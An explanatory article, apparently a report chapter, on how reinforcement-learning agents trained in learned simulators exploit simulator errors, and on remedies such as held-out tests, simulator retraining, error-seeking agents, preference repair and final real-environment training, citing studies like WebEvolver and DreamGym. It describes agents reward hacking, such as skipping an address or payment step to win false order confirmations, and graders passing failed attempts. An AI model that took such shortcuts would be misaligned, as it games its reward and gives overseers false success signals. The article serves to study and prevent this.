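The usual remedy is to split the tasks into a development set for regular checks and a final set that the developer uses once. The final set should include sites that don't appear in the development set, because tasks on one site share page layouts and rules. If the developer trains the agent further because of a poor final result, the final set has become a development set, and the next final test needs new tasks.

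### Cheaper warning signs

A developer can find some signs of exploitation without a real environment by testing the agent in a second simulator that it hasn't trained in, as Zeng and colleagues did with an unfamiliar simulated customer. A falling score there is a good reason to test the agent in the real environment early. A steady score is weaker evidence that the agent isn't exploiting an error, because both simulators may share it.

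The agent's behaviour can also suggest that it is exploiting a simulator error. In the checkout example, the hurried agent earns its reward in fewer steps and without entering an address. A program can count how many simulated successes skip a step that every real order needs. Reading rollouts can reveal shortcuts that no one thought to count. If 5% of simulated successes depend on a false confirmation, a random sample of 50 successes has a 92% chance of including at least one of these.

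*When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a warning sign from inside the environment model. It studies DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns an environment model from real experience and trains its policy on rollouts the model generates. The task was AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze and rarely receives a reward.

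At each step, DreamerV3's model predicts an internal summary of the situation and then corrects it using the real observation. KL divergence measures the size of the correction, so a low value means the observations barely change the model's predictions. The table gives averages over five runs, with the ratio calculated from the published rewards.

| Real steps | Imagined reward | Real reward | Ratio | KL divergence |
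|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 50 | 0.65 |
| 200,000 | 0.40 | 0.008 | 50 | 0.35 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 | 67 | 0.22 |
| 400,000 | 1.20 | 0.018 | 67 | 0.18 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 | 50 | 0.15 |

The imagined reward ended up about 50 times the real one, and the robot almost never succeeded in evaluation. The absolute difference between the two rewards shows the problem developing better than their ratio does, because the difference grew from about 0.1 to 1.47 while the ratio was already 50 at the first measurement.

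Khassanov reports that the fall in KL divergence precedes the gap by about 50,000 steps, with a correlation of −0.91. The published averages don't clearly show that KL divergence gives an early warning. Comparing it with the gap at the same step gives a correlation of −0.86, and any two quantities that change steadily throughout training will correlate strongly. Khassanov proposes intervening when KL divergence drops below 0.5, which happened at about 150,000 steps. By then the gap had already passed 0.1, the level at which another of the proposed remedies would intervene. Khassanov also uses a model to predict that three remedies together would shrink the gap about 14-fold, but had not yet tested this.

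The gap stayed below 0.05 when the robot received frequent rewards. Web tasks resemble the harder version because they give a single reward at the end. A frozen web simulator has no equivalent of this KL signal, because its predictions are never compared with new observations. The developer could get one only by occasionally running the current agent on a working copy of the website and measuring how well the simulator predicts the pages the agent reaches.

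### Retraining the simulator where the agent now goes

An agent may explore states the simulator never trained on and get responses that no longer match any real environment. Li and colleagues call this hallucination drift in their survey of text-based simulators. The direct remedy is to record real transitions from those states and train the simulator on them. In 2018, Kurutach and colleagues did this for their robots each time policy training stopped.

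*A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) describes the process as a game between the policy and the model. The policy maximises its reward inside the learned model, while the model minimises its prediction error on the real steps that the current policy takes. At equilibrium, when neither can do better by changing alone, the model correctly predicts how well the policy does, so the policy no longer gains from exploiting the model's errors.

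The policy may still fall short of the best possible one. Rajeswaran and colleagues derive a limit on this shortfall, part of which depends on how differently the best policy would behave in the model and in reality. Suppose the real shop lets customers reorder with one click, but the simulator always shows an error after that click. The agent learns to avoid the button, so the new recordings contain no clicks on it and the simulator keeps predicting the error.

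The policy and the model also have to change at different speeds. If both are fully optimised at every turn, the policy jumps to situations absent from the model's training data, the model is refitted to them, and training becomes unstable. If both take one small step at a time, training is stable but slow. Rajeswaran and colleagues let one lead by changing slowly while the other adapts quickly. One version changes the policy gradually and refits the model each time. The other fully optimises the policy but changes the model gradually, by adding new data to the old. On robot tasks, including controlling a many-jointed hand, these methods matched the final performance of a standard model-free method with less real experience.

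In the checkout example, the chance of finding the error depends on when the agent is checked. When 1% of the agent's attempts skip the address, a batch of 150 real attempts has a 22% chance of including no such attempts. When 10% skip it, the batch will include about 15, and the shop will refuse 13 or 14 of those. That is enough to expose the error, but by then the real success rate has fallen from 80% to 73%. Tests that skip the address on purpose, as in the audit before training, can find the error without waiting for the agent to exploit it.

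### What WebEvolver found

In *WebEvolver*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to live websites. Their agent, the language model Llama-3.3-70B, attempted 1,516 training tasks on real sites. The same model judged the attempts, and the agent then trained to imitate its own successes. They repeated this for further rounds. They also trained a second copy of Llama to predict the next page in the recorded sessions, first on the recordings from round 1 and then again after round 2.

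This simulator then generated sessions of up to seven steps for tasks the agent had failed on the real sites. Llama judged these sessions too, and the final agent trained on the successful ones and the real successes from the first round. The table gives success rates in percent on two sets of tasks on live sites.

| Agent | WebVoyager (473 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (53 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.0 | 18.9 |
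| After 1 round of real practice | 38.7 | 15.1 |
| After 2 rounds | 38.2 | 17.0 |
| After 3 rounds | 38.7 | 17.0 |
| Real practice plus simulated sessions | 42.5 | 22.6 |

Training only in the real environment stopped helping after one round, and adding simulated sessions raised the score by about 4 percentage points, or roughly 18 of the 473 tasks. That gain is only slightly larger than the standard error of 3 points for the difference between two independent samples. Fang and colleagues averaged two test runs but did not report a task-by-task comparison, so the gain is likely but not certain.

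The simulator improved when it trained on the agent's sessions. GPT-4o scored the predicted pages, and the average score rose from 39 out of 100 before training to 43 after the first round and 52 after the second. Accuracy fell over the course of a session, from 73 for the first predicted page to 45 for the fourth and later ones. Sessions ran for up to seven steps, so many of the training pages came from the later, less accurate steps.

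Fang and colleagues consider invented pages a minimal risk, and even a possible source of variety. Their training method partly supports this view, because the agent imitated one filtered batch of simulated sessions instead of repeatedly adjusting to the simulator's rewards. But the filter was a language model reading simulated pages, so it could pass an order that the simulator had falsely confirmed, and the agent would then imitate that order. The simulator's training data also came from attempts that had passed the filter, so it contained fewer failures than the agent encountered. WebWorld has the same gap.

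### Sending an agent to look for errors

A reward-seeking agent visits only some of the places where the simulator is wrong. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri train a separate policy to find the others. Ideally, the simulator would minimise its worst misjudgement of any policy:

min over simulators of max over π of |J(π) − Ĵ(π)|

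Finding that worst policy directly is difficult. They prove that the simulator's misjudgement of any policy is at most a constant times the highest total prediction error that a policy can accumulate in the real environment. A developer can therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning to reward an agent for reaching steps the simulator predicts badly, then train the simulator on the data it collects.

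In one experiment, each method got a million real steps on four control tasks, and a new policy was then trained purely in the resulting simulator. When the error-seeking agent collected the data, the new policy came close to the best possible real performance on all four tasks. When a reward-seeking agent collected the data and the simulator was trained by ordinary prediction, the new policy failed on three. This suggests a serious problem for methods that record only the current agent's behaviour, because a later policy trained in the simulator may visit states that agent never reached.

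In a separate test with five simulated systems, prediction error in the most sensitive regions fell by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. On one system, a pendulum, average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 even as error in the sensitive region fell from 0.178 to 0.081, so average error alone would have made the better simulator look worse. The comparison simulator trained only on the original data, so some of the advantage probably came just from having new data.

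Developers of web agents could reward an agent for finding cases where the simulator is wrong about facts that decide success, such as whether an order went through. This agent should run only on working copies of websites, because it might submit, delete or buy anything while looking for surprising responses. Dann and colleagues leave to future work language models and settings where the developer can't choose which data to collect.

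### Repairing a simulator from preferences

Sometimes no one can collect more real data. Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose asking people which of two simulated transitions is more realistic. Their method, RENEW, works in a loop:

1. Find states where an ensemble of models disagrees.
2. Generate pairs of possible next states from there.
3. Ask which one in each pair is more realistic.
4. Adjust the models to make the preferred one more probable, then measure the disagreement again.

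If the simulator gives one outcome probability p₁ and another p₂, the method predicts that a person will judge the first more realistic with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Suppose that for an order without an address, the simulator gives a confirmation a probability of 95% and an error message 5%. The method predicts a 5% chance that a person will choose the error message. If the person does choose it, the prediction was badly wrong, and training shifts probability toward the error message.

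As with the maze route that passes through a wall, the question has to be about realism and not success.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested the method on small puzzles and mazes. With 1,600 labels, transition accuracy improved at every maze size, and choosing uncertain cases worked better than choosing at random:

| Maze size | Before repair | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
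| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Correcting a simulator carelessly can make it less accurate. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game, training the simulator on 100,000 labels for randomly chosen cases raised its error from 0.038 to 0.043 because it forgot things it had already learned. RENEW lowered the error to 0.026.

Preferences carry much less information than real transitions. Without pretraining, it took about a million preference labels to reach an error comparable to that from 1,000 real transitions. A developer with a working copy of the environment should therefore try the action and record the result. Preferences make more sense for actions that no one can safely try.

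In the experiments, a program that knew the true rules supplied every label, rather than people. The researchers measured prediction error and model disagreement, but not whether policies trained in the repaired simulators did better in reality. People know general facts better than local ones. Almost anyone would doubt an order with no address, but few would know whether a particular shop requires a phone number. If every member of the ensemble makes the same mistake, RENEW is unlikely to request a label that would correct it.

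### Why a corrected simulator can be exploited again

After one simulator error is corrected, the agent can switch to exploiting another. Suppose the simulator confirms 95% of orders without an address, 90% of orders that skip payment and 80% of careful orders. Once the developer corrects the address error, the agent's best option in the simulator is to skip payment, which it may rarely have tried before. The recordings used for the repair therefore contain few examples of the payment error, and the next check in the real environment will show a new gap between simulated and real results. Careful ordering becomes the best option in the simulator only after both errors are corrected.

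The theory in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives no reason to expect that the simulator will ever stop needing repairs, since almost any remaining error makes it rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. But a repair can still be worthwhile if the remaining errors do little harm or are hard for the agent to find during training.

Retraining can also bring back old errors, as the Sokoban result suggests. The developer should keep a test for every known exploit and rerun all the tests after each repair. Simulated success rates from before and after a repair aren't comparable, so the developer also has to rerun the old checkpoints in the repaired simulator to see how the agent's performance has changed.

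Writing a rule as program code avoids the risk of forgetting it. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) goes further and verifies synthetic web environments before any agent trains in them. Its full method raised success over training in unverified environments by 6.2 points on WebArena-compatible tasks, 14.2 on the simplified shop WebShop and 16.5 on the short browser tasks in MiniWoB++. The full method also used more than a reward at the end of each task, so verification may not account for all of the gain.

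### Finishing training in the real environment

A developer can also correct the agent directly by ending training with a short period of practice in the real environment. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this with DreamGym in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*. DreamGym's simulator is a language model that writes a chain of reasoning before predicting the next state and the reward. It also looks up similar past experiences in a store that starts with real data and grows during training.

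*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, lists DreamGym and WebEvolver as methods in which the simulator and the agent develop together. WebEvolver retrains its simulator on real pages, while DreamGym's store grows with experiences generated by its own simulator. Those experiences can keep the simulator's answers consistent but can't show when one is wrong.

Chen and colleagues compared agents trained on 80,000 real transitions, agents trained only in DreamGym, and agents trained in DreamGym and then on 5,000 real transitions. The table averages their published success rates over three language models and two training algorithms. ALFWorld is a set of simulated household tasks.

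| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment only | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| DreamGym only | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

Adding a short phase of training in the real environment to DreamGym training raised scores on WebShop and ALFWorld by about 7 points. On average, the combination matched or beat training only in the real environment, with one-sixteenth of the real data. The added practice may have removed habits that worked only in the simulator, or it may have taught the agent more about the real task. Success rates inside DreamGym before and after the real phase would help distinguish these explanations, but the main comparison includes only benchmark scores.

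On WebArena, the real phase made almost no difference. The paper's text reports success rates above 30% there for agents trained purely in DreamGym, but its table, which is the safer source, gives 9.1% to 14.5%. The scores are mostly consistent with a test set of 165 tasks, so the advantage over real training is about nine tasks.

### Limits of the real check

Checks in a real environment take time and equipment. Hashmi and colleagues needed 1,800 browser episodes to test four agents. Chen and colleagues note that many environments need virtual machines and have no reliable way to reset after an attempt.

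An agent tested on live sites can take irreversible actions or be blocked, problems that simulators avoid. Live sites also change over time. Fang and colleagues excluded some websites that their system couldn't reach, and ran their tests twice within roughly the same period to limit the effect of changes.

Working copies avoid those problems but only approximate the live site. A copy of a shop may use a dummy payment service that approves every card, so an agent that enters an invalid card number would pass the check but fail for a real customer. Before trusting the copy, the developer should compare its responses with recorded responses from the live site, especially for actions the live site refused.

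The real grader can also be wrong. Fang and colleagues relied on GPT-4o to judge success on live sites, so its errors could affect their scores. In *PrimeSim*, an image classifier graded attempts inside the learned simulator and passed any attempt in which it classified at least one frame as a success. If such a classifier wrongly labeled one frame in 1,000 a success and its errors were independent, it would pass about 18% of failed attempts lasting 200 frames. The reference simulator avoided this problem by checking the true positions of the objects.

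A fixed set of tasks covers only the requests its designers thought of. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's error rate on tool calls rose from 13.5% with English instructions to 28.5% with Chinese ones. The model often interpreted the request correctly but filled in values in the user's language where the tool expected English. A web agent could pass every task in an English test set and still make this error.
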